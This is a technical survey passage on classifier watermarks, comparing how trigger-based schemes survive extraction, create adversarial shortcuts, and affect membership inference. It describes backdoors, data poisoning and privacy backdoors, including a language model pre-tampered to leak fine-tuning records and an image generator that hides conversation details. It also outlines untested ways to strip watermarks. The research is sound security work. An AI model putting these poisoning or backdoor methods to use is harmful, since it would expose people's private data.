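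With 100 triggers on CIFAR-10, surrogates of the margin-watermarked model matched 82% of the triggers when trained on its probabilities and 51% when trained on its labels alone. The figures were 51% and 36% for EWE, and 8% and 6% for smoothing. When the thief added the true labels of the training pictures, surrogates still matched 73% of the triggers for the margin watermark, compared with 2% for EWE. The triggers have random wrong labels in ten classes, so any of these margin results would easily identify a copy.

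However, the margin model was only 87.8% accurate, compared with 93.1% for a model with the same kind of triggers and ordinary training. The thief's surrogates were all three to five percentage points more accurate than the model they copied. The larger enclaves probably included ordinary pictures, which the margin model misclassified.

### Shortcuts an attacker can use

In 2024, Zhu, Liang and colleagues argued in *Reliable Model Watermarking* that this kind of damage does more than reduce accuracy. A model that memorises triggers learns a shortcut from some feature of a picture to a label, regardless of what the picture shows. Designers had assumed that only someone with the secret trigger could use the shortcut. Jia and Lv had both tested attacks that try to reconstruct the trigger, and considered them failures because the result didn't match the real trigger. Zhu and colleagues observed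 that an attacker who just wants the model to make mistakes doesn't need a match.

They looked for a single pattern $\delta$ that causes as many errors as possible when added to any picture:

$$
\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\sum_{(x,y)}L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big).
$$

The pattern could change at most 200 pixels, less than 0.5% of a picture. A second attack could change only 50 pixels but chose them separately for each picture. The models were ResNet-18 classifiers trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

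| Watermark | Accuracy without attack | Success of one pattern for all pictures | Success of a separate change for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 2.4% | 32.4% |
| EWE | 95.9% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Smoothing | 97.2% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Margin | 89.8% | 12.3% | 38.9% |
| MEA-Defender | 87.9% | 67.1% | 80.1% |
| Zhu's own scheme | 98.0% | 2.5% | 21.2% |

The smoothing result is the most worrying for an owner. One pattern on a sticker or an image overlay could make the model fail on most pictures, but an ordinary test would not reveal this weakness because the model loses only about one point of accuracy.

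Further results link the weakness to the watermark. Although the attack could cause any error, the EWE model often misclassified inputs as the watermark's target class. When Zhu and colleagues aimed the attack from the trigger's source class to its target class, it succeeded 80.8% of the time for EWE and 75.2% for smoothing, compared with 8.4% for an unmarked model.

The evidence against the margin method is weaker. The marked model misclassified 10.2% of pictures before any attack. If the 12.3% includes those pictures, the universal pattern added only about two points. Zhu and colleagues attribute this robustness to the adversarial training on the triggers, which also makes the model harder to fool on other pictures. When they gave an unmarked model adversarial training too, it was consistently more robust than the marked one. They also searched for a pattern that would correct the false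 labels when subtracted from the triggers. Adding that pattern to new pictures fooled the model much more often than random noise did, so some shortcut exists. Judging by the table, though, it seems much harder to exploit than EWE's.

These attacks use the model's weights and training images, which a customer normally lacks, but a customer can extract a surrogate model and use it to prepare the pattern. With MEA-Defender, patterns prepared this way fooled the marked model 47.9% of the time, while patterns prepared on an unmarked model worked 15.9% of the time. A watermark that transfers well to surrogates therefore also helps attackers who only want to fool the model, not steal it.

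Zhu and colleagues conclude that all watermarks planted with wrong labels create exploitable shortcuts. They cite theoretical work showing that memorising wrong labels makes a model less robust, but they tested only four hardened designs, not Adi's simpler one. All the models in the table are small and have ten classes. They measured harm from adversarial examples, which doesn't directly show whether the model leaks its training data.

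### A watermark that breaks one class

Zhu and colleagues built a deliberately crude watermark to show what the usual tests miss. They relabeled unaltered pictures from one class as another and trained on them after every ordinary batch. On CIFAR-100, this "trivial" watermark survived extraction better than the best published schemes.

The watermark survived extraction because it damaged the model's accuracy on one class, the source class of the triggers. Repeated training on the false labels moved the decision boundary until the model also mislabelled other pictures of that class. The thief's ordinary queries included such pictures, so the surrogate learned the watermark from the wrong answers. In the extreme case, the model mislabelled the entire class. With 100 classes, that lowers overall accuracy by only about one percentage point, so a designer who reports overall accuracy and survival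 after extraction could make the watermark look excellent. Training on the triggers less often restored accuracy on the source class, but the watermark then disappeared quickly during extraction.

Two published schemes seem to depend partly on training pictures that the watermarked model misclassifies. On CIFAR-10, the margin model correctly classified only 88.5% of its own training pictures and the MEA-Defender model 95.3%, although a normal ResNet-18 gets nearly all of them right. When Zhu and colleagues removed the misclassified pictures from the thief's queries and repeated the extraction, the share of triggers that the surrogate matched fell from 78.6% to 53.4% for the margin method and from 87.8% to 30.4% for MEA-Defender.

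Errors on ordinary pictures therefore explain most of MEA-Defender's survival but less than half of the margin method's. A score of 53% would still be enough to identify a copy, and most thieves couldn't filter their queries this way because they wouldn't have the true labels. Designers should still report accuracy for the classes involved in the watermark as well as overall accuracy.

### Correct answers to hard pictures

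Zhu and colleagues instead identify a stolen model by its correct answers on images that other classifiers get wrong. The owner creates these images, each with a clear correct label, and trains the protected model to classify them correctly, so the model has no false labels to memorise.

A diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise, makes these pictures. The owner asks it for a certain class and interferes at three points:

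1. They adjust the initial noise so that the finished picture is likely to fool a classifier, which mostly affects shape and composition.
2. They push the picture further in that direction at each step of noise removal.
3. They edit the finished picture until it fools the classifier reliably, while the diffusion model keeps it realistic.

Surrogates don't automatically learn these answers, so the owner also trains the model to be easy to imitate. The model learns to give similar answers when a patch of a picture is missing, and the owner softens its output probabilities with a temperature, as in distillation. The training also favours weights that still perform well after small changes. These methods apply to the whole training set, whereas the older designs concentrated on the triggers.

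A very good unrelated model might also classify the hard pictures correctly, so the owner keeps a second set of generated pictures that the protected model misclassifies. The watermark score is the accuracy on the hard pictures minus the accuracy on the second set. Unmarked models scored between −1% and 0.2%. The table compares the designs on CIFAR-10, with this score in the last row and ordinary watermark accuracy in the others.

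| Watermark | Model accuracy | After pruning and fine-tuning | After extraction | After query filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWE | 93.3% | 81.4% | 40.8% | 78.8% |
| Smoothing | 94.0% | 75.8% | 2.4% | 73.8% |
| Margin | 85.7% | 10.4% | 78.6% | 75.2% |
| MEA-Defender | 85.0% | 79.4% | 87.8% | 34.2% |
| Zhu's own scheme | 94.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% | 91.8% |

Zhu's scheme also did best after extraction on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, with scores of 83% and 68%. It also worked on EfficientNetV2, a more modern network, where surrogates scored 80% or more. These are the designers' own results. Their one attack with adversarial training had a larger effect: fine-tuning the stolen model on adversarial examples reduced the score to 55.7% and accuracy to 88.9%.

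That attack may lead to a better one. The score depends on the model misclassifying the second set of pictures. A thief who knows the scheme could generate similar hard pictures and train the stolen model to classify them correctly, raising its accuracy on both sets. If this worked, it would lower the score while improving the stolen model. Zhu and colleagues did not try it.

The two sets also create a new way to make false claims of ownership. Anyone with access to a model can generate hard pictures, sort them by whether the model gets them right, and present the two sets as evidence. As with other triggers, the defences are a dated commitment and a test on unrelated models.

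### Making the trigger more precise

Qiu and colleagues kept the wrong labels in SEW (Specificity-Enhanced Watermarking) but made the model react to fewer inputs. This makes it harder for an attacker to find "approximate keys", inputs that can stand in for the trigger.

To measure how precise a trigger is, Qiu and colleagues add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to it and adjust the amount step by step:

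$$
\sigma\leftarrow\sigma+\eta\Big[f_{y_t}(x_t+\epsilon_\sigma)-\max_{j\neq y_t}f_j(x_t+\epsilon_\sigma)\Big].
$$

Here $f_j$ is the probability of label $j$, $y_t$ is the watermark's target label, $\epsilon_\sigma$ is the noise and $\eta$ is the step size. If the target label has a probability of 90% and the next most likely label has 5%, the noise level $\sigma$ increases. It settles where the two probabilities are equal. A smaller final $\sigma$ means a more precise trigger.

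To plant the watermark, the owner adds pictures with two versions of each trigger to the ordinary data. Pictures with the exact trigger, a random patch of 6 by 6 pixels, get the target label, while pictures with a noisy version of the patch keep their true labels. This teaches the model to react to the patch and ignore near copies. The amount of noise updates automatically every 100 training steps, which adds about one second to a 73-second training pass.

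The table shows how much of several CIFAR-10 watermarks survived three attacks that reconstruct triggers.

| Watermark | Noise tolerance $\sigma$ | After Dehydra | After MOTH | After FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEW's patch, without noisy copies | 0.357 | 2.7% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| SEW | 0.036 | 98.7% | 97.7% | 98.3% |
| EWE | 0.386 | 4.7% | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Margin | 0.106 | 23.0% | 37.3% | 98.3% |
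| Abstract images (Adi) | 0.066 | 14.7% | 76.3% | 97.0% |
| Invisible triggers that vary by picture (ISSBA) | 0.037 | 4.3% | 79.0% | 85.7% |

The first two rows are strong evidence because they differ only in the noisy copies. SEW was also only 0.4 points less accurate than an unmarked model. But precision can't be the whole explanation, because Dehydra reduced the ISSBA watermark to 4.3% even though it is almost exactly as precise as SEW. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that other features of a watermark matter.

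By one calculation, SEW also reduces the number of possible approximate keys by a factor of about $10^{108}$. This factor comes from making the tolerance roughly ten times smaller for each of the patch's 108 colour values. It exaggerates the attacker's difficulty, since attackers follow the model's gradients rather than searching at random. The tenfold reduction in tolerance is more informative.

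Kim's margin method trains the model to keep the false label around each trigger, whereas Qiu and colleagues' SEW trains it to return to the true label there. The large false-label regions that the margin method creates survive extraction, but they take space from ordinary images. SEW's smaller regions are harder to reconstruct, but they give a surrogate model less to learn from, so SEW would probably do badly against extraction, which Qiu and colleagues did not test. SEW suits openly published models, where a thief already has the weights.

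A precise trigger is also fragile. A thief who knows about SEW could add noise to every query so that the owner's patch no longer works. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 cut the watermark accuracy from 100% to 15%, but it also cut ordinary accuracy from 93% to 63%, which is too large a loss for most thieves to accept.

### Using more than the top answer

Hu, Chen and colleagues argue in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (2024, revised August 2026) that accuracy and robustness conflict because the watermark is placed in the predicted label. If the triggers look nothing like ordinary inputs, some model can always do the ordinary task perfectly while ignoring them, so a thief can in principle remove the watermark without losing accuracy on that task. Triggers that resemble ordinary inputs avoid this weakness, but the label must then both classify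 the input and carry the watermark.

Let $\hat Y$ be the predicted label, $Y$ the true class, $Y_w$ the watermark's label and $C$ the number of classes. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much $A$ tells us about $B$. Hu and colleagues prove that

$$
I(\hat Y;Y_w\mid Y)\le \log C-I(\hat Y;Y).
$$

With ten equally common classes, a label can carry at most $\log_2 10\approx 3.3$ bits. A model that always outputs the true class uses all of these bits, leaving none for the watermark.

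The inequality is correct, but it applies only to pictures on which the model must both answer correctly and carry the watermark. An owner can let the model answer wrongly on 100 secret triggers that no customer will ever send, which is why Adi's watermark reduces accuracy by almost nothing. The conflict between accuracy and watermarking becomes serious when the watermark must survive removal, because the model may then have to give wrong answers on ordinary pictures too, as in Zhu's trivial watermark.

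Hu and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation. They used 250 rotated CIFAR-10 pictures from one class as triggers. Giving them all the same wrong label lowered the model's accuracy by 11.3 points, about what it would lose by misclassifying every picture in one of the ten classes. Random labels lowered it by only 2.3 points, but fine-tuning reduced the watermark accuracy from 92% to 16%, and distillation reduced it to 13%.

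TOPMark leaves the model's top label unchanged and hides the watermark in the probabilities of the other labels. Each trigger stores one bit, a 0 or a 1. A secret key, combined with the names of the owner and the model, divides the labels into two groups. To read the bit, the owner excludes the top label, averages the remaining probabilities in each group, and checks which group has the higher average.

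Suppose a model is 90% sure that a rotated picture shows a frog. The key puts four of the other nine classes in group 0 and five in group 1. If group 0 receives 8% in total and group 1 receives 2%, the averages are 2% and 0.4%, so the picture reads as 0. To store a 1, training moves most of the remaining 10% to group 1, and the answer is still "frog". The training loss is

$$
L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{CE}}\big(q(S_k),Y_w\big)\big],
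$$

where $S_k$ is the list of the $k$ highest probabilities, $q$ is the reading rule and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. The rule has no adjustable parts, so a false claimant can't tune it to fit someone else's model.

TOPMark lowered accuracy by at most 0.3 points on six datasets of pictures, news texts and shopping records. Hu and colleagues compared it with older schemes on three picture datasets, giving the thief 20% of the training data. For each test, they trained 20 marked and 20 unmarked models and set the threshold so that at most one unmarked model was wrongly identified as marked. The last column shows the share of stolen models the owner could still identify, averaged over fine-tuning, two kinds of pruning and distillation.

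| Scheme | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Stolen models identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 94.6% | 75.6% | |
| Stamped logos (Zhang) | 94.2% | 74.6% | 42.7% |
| Abstract images (Adi) | 94.1% | 74.6% | 64.5% |
| EWE | 91.5% | 69.2% | 80.5% |
| Smoothing, queries only | 92.4% | 72.2% | 62.3% |
| Smoothing, with the weights | 92.4% | 72.2% | 88.6% |
| MEA-Defender | 76.9% | 59.9% | 62.5% |
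| Class-feature (Xiao) | 93.7% | 73.4% | 79.5% |
| TOPMark | 94.6% | 75.6% | 99.5% |

This result is impressive, but the test allows a false accusation rate of one in twenty, and 20 unmarked models are too few to show how TOPMark would do at a stricter rate such as one in a thousand. MEA-Defender did worse here than in its own paper, partly because the thief had less data. On CIFAR-100, distillation with a fifth of the training set removed its watermark completely.

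To check for the watermark, the owner needs to see more than one label. Three probabilities worked nearly as well as the full list, and Hu and colleagues point out that many commercial services already return several. But in a dispute, the thief runs the service and can choose to return only the top label.

A less obvious trick would be to report the top probability unchanged and divide the rest equally among the other labels. Both groups would then have the same average, however many labels there are, so the watermark would be unreadable, but the model would be just as accurate. Hu and colleagues tested random noise, which is much easier to withstand because averaging cancels most of it. If the noise on each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and the groups have $n_0$ and $n_1$ labels, the difference between the group averages has variance $\sigma^2(1/n_0+1/n_1)$. With two groups of 50 labels,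 that is only $0.04\sigma^2$.

TOPMark did well when a thief extracted a surrogate using only labels and then offered full probabilities. The owner identified every surrogate on CIFAR-10 but only 55% on CIFAR-100, where the surrogates were of little use to the thief because their accuracy had dropped from 75.6% to 52.5%.

### Later adaptive tests

Lee and colleagues published their adaptive attacks in 2021, before the smoothing, margin and MEA-Defender schemes existed. Their comparison included a scheme that ties triggers to ordinary features, as EWE does, but on CIFAR-10 its watermark was too weak to be very useful even before an attack.

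Most later outside tests of the hardened designs come from people proposing a competitor. Zhu's filtered queries come closest to an adaptive attack, because they target the errors that help the margin method and MEA-Defender survive. Qiu and Hu used strong general attacks not built around any of the older designs, and these already did serious damage. Dehydra, for example, reduced EWE to 4.7%.

The only adaptive tests of SEW, TOPMark and Zhu's correct-answer scheme so far seem to be those run by their designers. Qiu and colleagues added noise to the queries, Hu and colleagues added noise to the outputs and ran Dehydra with full access to the weights, and Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on adversarial examples. Dehydra weakened TOPMark only by also reducing accuracy, but it is a general attack that doesn't exploit how TOPMark stores its bits. An outside tester could start with equalised probabilities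 for TOPMark, extraction for SEW, and extra training on generated pictures for Zhu's scheme. A thief could try all three without knowing any of the owner's secrets.

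## Whether planted triggers make training data easier to identify

Wrong labels on triggers can make a model easier to fool, and might also make it easier to identify the records it was trained on. The usual argument is that memorising the triggers widens the difference between the model's behaviour on records it has seen and on records it hasn't, which membership inference exploits. This holds for the triggers themselves, but it is much less clear that the difference also widens for the ordinary training data, which is usually where the people whose privacy is at risk appear.

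### From triggers to ordinary records

To measure how far a classifier has memorised a training example, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, compare models trained with and without it:

$$
\text{mem}(x,y)=\Pr[f_{S}(x)=y]-\Pr[f_{S\setminus (x,y)}(x)=y].
$$

Here $S$ is the training set and $f_S$ is a model trained on it. Adi's marked CIFAR-10 model gave every abstract image its assigned label, and the unmarked model did so for 7% of them, so memorisation averaged about 0.93 out of 1. Adi left out all 100 images at once rather than one at a time, but the images are unrelated, so this should make little difference. A typical photograph of a truck scores close to 0, because the model classifies it correctly whether or not the photograph was in the training set.

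Large networks already classify nearly all their training data correctly, so the first probability in the formula has little room to grow. A trigger can therefore make memorisation of an ordinary record much stronger only by lowering the second probability, which means making a model trained without the record worse at classifying it. A copy of the record with a wrong label would do this, but a swirl of colour labelled "automobile" seems unlikely to. Jia and colleagues' small digit classifier used different units for triggers and for ordinary digits, which also suggests that a network can store triggers without disturbing much else.

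However, the presence of one record can affect whether another is exposed. Duddu and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers removed the most exposed records and retrained the model, which then memorised and exposed others. Adding unusual examples might conceivably protect some records, but that experiment doesn't show that it does.

Triggers may contain private data. If a hospital gives real scans false labels and uses them as triggers, the model memorises those scans more strongly than almost all its other training data. A simple attack that checks the loss on the true diagnosis would miss these scans. If the model gives the false label a probability of 99%, the true label gets at most 1%, so its loss is at least 4.6 and the attacker concludes that the scan was not in the training data. An attacker who knows about watermarking would be suspicious of a scan that other models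 classify correctly and this one confidently gets wrong. Using abstract images as triggers avoids the problem because they contain no personal data.

### How much wider the gap becomes

A model overfits when it is more accurate on its training data than on new data. The crudest membership inference attack uses only this difference and guesses "member" whenever the model gives the right label. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its guesses are correct at a rate of

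$$
\frac{1}{2}+\frac{A_{\text{train}}-A_{\text{test}}}{2},
$$

where $A_{\text{train}}$ and $A_{\text{test}}$ are the model's accuracies on the two kinds of data. Adi's CIFAR-100 model was 74.01% accurate on test pictures without a watermark and 73.62% accurate with one planted after normal training. If both versions got all their ordinary training pictures right, the attack would succeed 63.0% of the time on the first and 63.2% on the second. The watermark would hardly matter.

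Duddu and colleagues used a small artificial dataset to show that a network can memorise without overfitting. They moved the training points of two classes close together and left the test points well apart. The network memorised some training points, but its accuracy was the same on the training and test sets. Triggers have a similar effect because the network memorises them and the test set contains no examples of that kind.

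For the more robust designs, a loss of test accuracy is a poor guide to how easily training data can be identified. In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, Kim's margin model and MEA-Defender had almost the same test accuracy (85.7% and 85.0%) but different accuracies on their training pictures (88.5% and 95.3%). The crude attack would therefore succeed about 51.4% of the time on the margin model and 55.2% on MEA-Defender, compared with 53% on a normal network that fits all its training pictures and gets 94% of new ones right. By this measure, the margin watermark would make members slightly harder to find, and MEA-Defender slightly easier.

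These figures are calculated from published accuracies, not measured by attacking the models, and they ignore differences in confidence, which most attacks use. That omission may matter for the margin method. Duddu and colleagues report that training a model against adversarial examples makes membership inference easier, because it increases the influence of some records on the model. Kim's method trains this way only on the triggers, so the effect on ordinary records could be small. The finding also matters to anyone who uses adversarial training to protect a model against false ownership claims, since that training covers the ordinary data too.

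### Influence matters more than memorisation

Stronger attacks examine one record at a time. The attacker trains a group of shadow models, half with the record in their training data and half without it, and notes how confident each is in the record's label. They fit a bell curve to each half and ask which curve better explains the real model's confidence $s$ (on a logarithmic scale):

$$
\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\,\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.
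$$

The means $\mu$ and variances $\sigma^2$ come from the shadow models. A large $\Lambda$ suggests that the record was in the training data. The attack works well when training on the record changes the model's confidence so much that the two curves barely overlap.

In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) asked how someone who can add a few examples to the training data could separate the curves. The attacker would learn even less than before by adding correct copies of the target record, because the model would then memorise the record very well whether or not the original was in the training data.

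A simple classifier illustrates a more effective attack. Suppose a model labels each picture by a vote among its five nearest neighbours in the training data. The attacker adds four exact copies of the target picture, two with the right label and two with a particular wrong label, and a slightly altered copy with the same wrong label. If the original is in the training data, the target's five nearest neighbours are the original and its four exact copies, so the right label wins by three votes to two. If the original is missing, the altered copy takes its place and the wrong label wins by three to two. The attacker can therefore tell with certainty from the model's label whether the original was in the training data.

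Wrong labels have a similar effect on neural networks, although networks don't count votes like this. After training on several copies of a ship picture labelled "frog", a network will assign a lower probability to "ship". Including one correctly labelled original in the training data can then noticeably raise that probability.

### Poisoning aimed at individual pictures

Tramèr and colleagues chose 250 CIFAR-10 pictures at random and added between 1 and 16 mislabelled copies of each to the training data. They trained 128 models, each on a random half of the original data plus all the mislabelled copies, and attacked each model using the other 127 as shadow models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, one mislabelled copy multiplied the share of training-set members the attack found by 1.75, and eight copies raised it from 7% to 59%.

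| Dataset | Members found at 0.1% false positives, clean data | With mislabelled copies | False positives when finding half the members, clean data | With mislabelled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7% | 59% | 24% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22% | 69% | 2.5% | 0.025% |

For one picture of a ship, the unpoisoned models were at least 99.98% confident in the right label, whether or not they had trained on it. When the training data included 16 mislabelled copies of the picture, models that had also trained on the original gave "ship" a probability between 0.4% and 28.5%. The other models gave it at most 2.4%, so any probability above that showed that a model had trained on the original.

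Planting mislabelled copies increased the risk most for ordinary-looking pictures. Among the 5% that were hardest to identify beforehand, four mislabelled copies raised the attack's success from 0.1% to 43%. For the pictures that were easiest to identify, success was already 73% and changed little, mostly because those pictures were outliers. A person whose record looks unremarkable is thus normally fairly safe, but not if somebody poisons the model with mislabelled copies of that record.

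For watermarks, the most important result is that memorising many wrong labels did not, by itself, expose the pictures that Tramèr and colleagues did not target. The attack was no more successful on these pictures than before, even with up to 4,000 mislabelled pictures alongside 25,000 ordinary ones. That is 16 mislabelled pictures for every 100 ordinary ones, while Adi's triggers appear about twice for every 100. The poisoned models were also less accurate, at 88% compared with 92%, which is a much larger loss than Adi's watermark causes.

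The mislabelled picture doesn't have to be an exact copy. When the attacker used four copies of a picture that only looked similar, the share of members found fell by a factor of less than 1.6. The copies all need the same wrong label, though. Four copies with four different wrong labels did worse than no poisoning at low false-positive rates, because the model spread its confidence over many classes and it made little difference whether the original was in the training data.

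Tramèr and colleagues had to control half of the training data to expose all the pictures at once. They combined 12,500 ordinary pictures with 12,500 others that all had the same label. The share of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose from 9% to 16%. Watermarks need far fewer than 12,500 triggers.

### Poisoning a whole class

An attacker can make ordinary training records easier to identify, without knowing them individually, by adding mislabelled examples of the same class. In *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022) added aeroplane pictures from outside the victim's data to the training set, each with a random wrong label. This raised the AUC of a simple membership inference attack on the ordinary aeroplane pictures from 0.69 to 0.93.

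Both groups show aeroplanes, so the model can't separate them by what aeroplanes generally look like. To get its training labels right, it has to learn details of individual pictures, which don't help it classify new aeroplanes. This widens the gap between its performance on seen and unseen aeroplanes.

However, half of the aeroplanes in this attack had wrong labels. The clean training set had 10,000 pictures spread evenly over ten classes, so about 1,000 showed aeroplanes, and the attackers added 1,000 mislabelled ones. A watermark with 100 triggers from one CIFAR-10 class would add 100 mislabelled pictures to 5,000 correctly labelled ones. The owner usually repeats the triggers during training, which increases their weight but adds no new conflicting labels.

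Chen, Shen and colleagues also found a way to do this with labels that look correct. It works on models built on top of a public feature extractor $g$, a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers. The attacker starts with a picture $x$ of, say, a truck, and a picture $x_{\text{base}}$ of an aeroplane, and looks for

$$
x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'}\;\|g(x')-g(x_{\text{base}})\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon .
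$$

The resulting picture still looks like a truck and keeps the label "truck", but its features are those of an aeroplane. The classifier on top receives only the features, so the picture has the same effect in training as another mislabelled aeroplane. An owner who checks the training pictures by eye would find nothing wrong.

MEA-Defender deliberately creates a similar conflict by giving its mixtures a third label while keeping the features of real aeroplanes and cars. This could force the model to learn more about individual aeroplanes and cars, which would fit the wide accuracy gap calculated above. Confirming this would require an attack on the two source classes.

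### Poisoning a model before others train it

*Privacy Backdoors* (Wen, Marchyok and colleagues, 2024) moves the attack to an earlier stage. Many companies download a pre-trained model and fine-tune it on their own data. The attacker tampers with the pre-trained model so that the fine-tuned model leaks more about that data. The attacker needs a list of target records but no access to the company's training set.

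For image models, the attacker trains the pre-trained model to do badly on the target records and well on other data:

$$
\min_\theta\;\frac{\alpha}{|D_{\text{aux}}|}\sum_{D_{\text{aux}}}L(f_\theta(x),y)\;-\;\frac{1-\alpha}{|D_{\text{target}}|}\sum_{D_{\text{target}}}L(f_\theta(x),y).
$$

$D_{\text{aux}}$ is a set of harmless examples that keeps the model useful, and $\alpha$ balances the two aims. If the company then fine-tunes on a target record, the loss on that record drops sharply; otherwise it stays high. With 1,000 target pictures, the attack's AUC rose from 0.511 to 0.680 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.744 to 0.932 on ImageNet, while the finished models lost less than one point of accuracy.

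This method did not work well on language models, so Wen and colleagues did the reverse and made the model memorise the target records in advance. Fine-tuning on the company's data then makes the model forget the target records that are not in that data. They tested this on a small language model, using records of personal information. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified 87.4% of the target records that were in the company's data, compared with 4.9% for a model that had not been altered beforehand.

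It also found 66.4% of the members among records the attacker had not targeted. Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, found that untargeted pictures were unaffected. Similarity probably explains the difference. The untargeted records came from the same collection as the targets and held the same kind of personal details, whereas two random CIFAR-10 pictures may have little in common. If so, a language model's watermark could affect ordinary records that resemble its triggers, and a trigger made of rare tokens would be safer than one that looks like a customer's name and address.

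Both attacks on pre-trained models work because the attacker trained directly on the records they wanted to expose. An owner planting a watermark has no reason to do that. A dishonest provider might do it, and could also plant marks that leak other information. In *The Poisoned Conversation* (2026), for example, certain words make an image generator hide details of the user's conversation in its pictures. This leaks information about users rather than training data.

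### Backdoors without a target

A trigger watermark is a backdoor, so the nearest evidence comes from Goto, Ashizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference Attacks?*. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 250 target pictures, but added versions with a backdoor trigger instead of plain mislabelled copies. They tried four kinds of backdoor. BadNets, the original kind, stamps a visible pattern on pictures and gives them a label chosen by the attacker. The other three were designed to be harder to detect in the picture, in the network's internal features, or in both.

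The table shows results for the largest dose, 16 added examples per target. Backdoor success is the share of triggered pictures that received the attacker's label.

| Added to the training data | Attack AUC | Test accuracy | Backdoor's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 90.9% | |
| Mislabelled copies (Truth Serum) | 0.98 | 84.7% | |
| BadNets | 0.55 | 90.8% | 94.3% |
| TaCT | 0.51 | 90.8% | 82.2% |
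| LIRA | 0.50 | 68.1% | 70.3% |
| IBD | 0.64 | 77.1% | 12.5% |

The mislabelled copies made the attack almost perfect, while the two backdoors that left the model accurate made it slightly less successful than on a clean model. The last two rows are weak evidence about watermarks because those models were too inaccurate for anyone to use. Goto and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to using too few triggers for methods that need as many triggers as clean samples. The IBD model was the only backdoored one that leaked more than the clean model, but its backdoor hardly worked, so its low test accuracy is a more likely cause of the leak.

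A stamp makes such a difference because the network can learn to associate the wrong label with the stamp. When a plain copy of a ship is labelled "frog", the same picture has two conflicting labels, and the model has to treat one of them as an exception. When the copy also has a white square in the corner, the model can learn that white squares mean "frog" and go on treating the original as a normal ship. Goto and colleagues saw this in the networks' internal features. Plain mislabelled copies moved the target pictures away from the other training pictures and made them outliers, while the backdoors left them among the others.

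It is less clear why the backdoors lowered the AUC. TaCT's drop may be partly because it normally adds some triggered pictures with their true labels, so that the trigger works only on a chosen class. A correctly labelled near-copy helps the model recognise the target whether or not the target was in the training data. The correct copies that Tramèr and colleagues warned against are useless for the same reason. BadNets has no such examples, so something else must explain its smaller drop.

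Goto and colleagues conclude that backdoors cannot assist membership inference, but their evidence is too limited to support that claim. They used one dataset and one network design, and only two of their backdoored models were accurate enough to be realistic. Their tables give only averages, which would hide a leak that affected only a few records. However, the test was demanding in one respect, because it targeted the pictures from which the triggers came, and these were the ordinary records most likely to be exposed.

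### Which experiment a watermark resembles

Zhang's stamped-pattern watermark is built almost like a BadNets backdoor, so Goto and colleagues' result for BadNets is close to a direct measurement of this watermark's effect. Other watermarks look more like the poisoning that did expose ordinary records. The last column of this table is an inference from the experiments above.

| Triggers | Closest experiment | Likely effect on ordinary records |
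|---|---|---|
| Abstract or unrelated pictures | Untargeted pictures in Tramèr and colleagues' test | Little or none |
| Stamped or noisy copies of ordinary pictures | BadNets in Goto and colleagues' test | Little or none on average |
| Unaltered ordinary pictures with false labels | Mislabelled copies in Tramèr and colleagues' test | Strong for near-copies, otherwise little |
| Many relabelled pictures from one class | Mislabelled aeroplanes in Chen, Shen and colleagues' test | Possibly strong within that class |
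| Mixtures with the features of two classes | Altered pictures with normal labels in Chen, Shen and colleagues' test | Uncertain, mainly within those classes |

When triggers are unaltered pictures with false labels, the privacy risk depends on whether the training data contains something very similar. Tramèr and colleagues needed only eight mislabelled copies to expose each target. An owner who follows Adi's training schedule shows the model each trigger about ten times per pass, which would be enough to expose a near-copy. Suppose a hospital has two scans of the same patient taken minutes apart, uses one as a trigger and leaves the other in the training data with its correct diagnosis. The hospital has then accidentally carried out a targeted attack on that patient. Removing near-duplicates of the triggers from the training set would prevent this.

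Zhu and colleagues' crude watermark, which relabels pictures from one class as another, is the closest match to the attack on aeroplanes. At moderate strength, the model might still classify its training pictures of that class correctly while misclassifying new ones, which would make the training pictures easy to identify. At full strength, it misclassifies both, so this difference disappears. An owner therefore can't assume that the leak grows steadily with the watermark's strength.

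An outside attacker would also know less than the poisoners in these experiments. Tramèr and colleagues put their own mislabelled copies into every shadow model's training data, so that the shadow models resembled the real one. A watermark's triggers are secret, so an outside attacker can only imitate them. This secrecy gives limited protection, though, because the attack can work without shadow models. With 16 mislabelled copies per target, Tramèr and colleagues identified 43% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% by setting one confidence threshold for all the pictures.

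### Direct measurements

Duddu and colleagues surveyed the field in 2023 and found no earlier evaluations of membership inference or three related attacks on watermarked models. In data reconstruction, which includes model inversion, an attacker tries to rebuild training records from the model. In attribute inference, the attacker tries to infer a missing detail of a known record, such as a person's race. In distribution inference, the attacker tries to infer a property of the whole dataset, such as the share of women in it.

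They had no measurements, so they reasoned by analogy with poisoning. They conjectured that watermarks would increase all four risks, especially when the triggers come from rare classes. They expected that memorising the triggers would complicate the boundary between classes and make unusual records near it easier to identify. Later papers sometimes cite this kind of reasoning as if the leak were an established fact. The hypothesis is reasonable for triggers that contradict ordinary records, but BadNets is also a form of poisoning that makes the model memorise wrong labels, and it did not have the predicted effect in Goto and colleagues' experiment.

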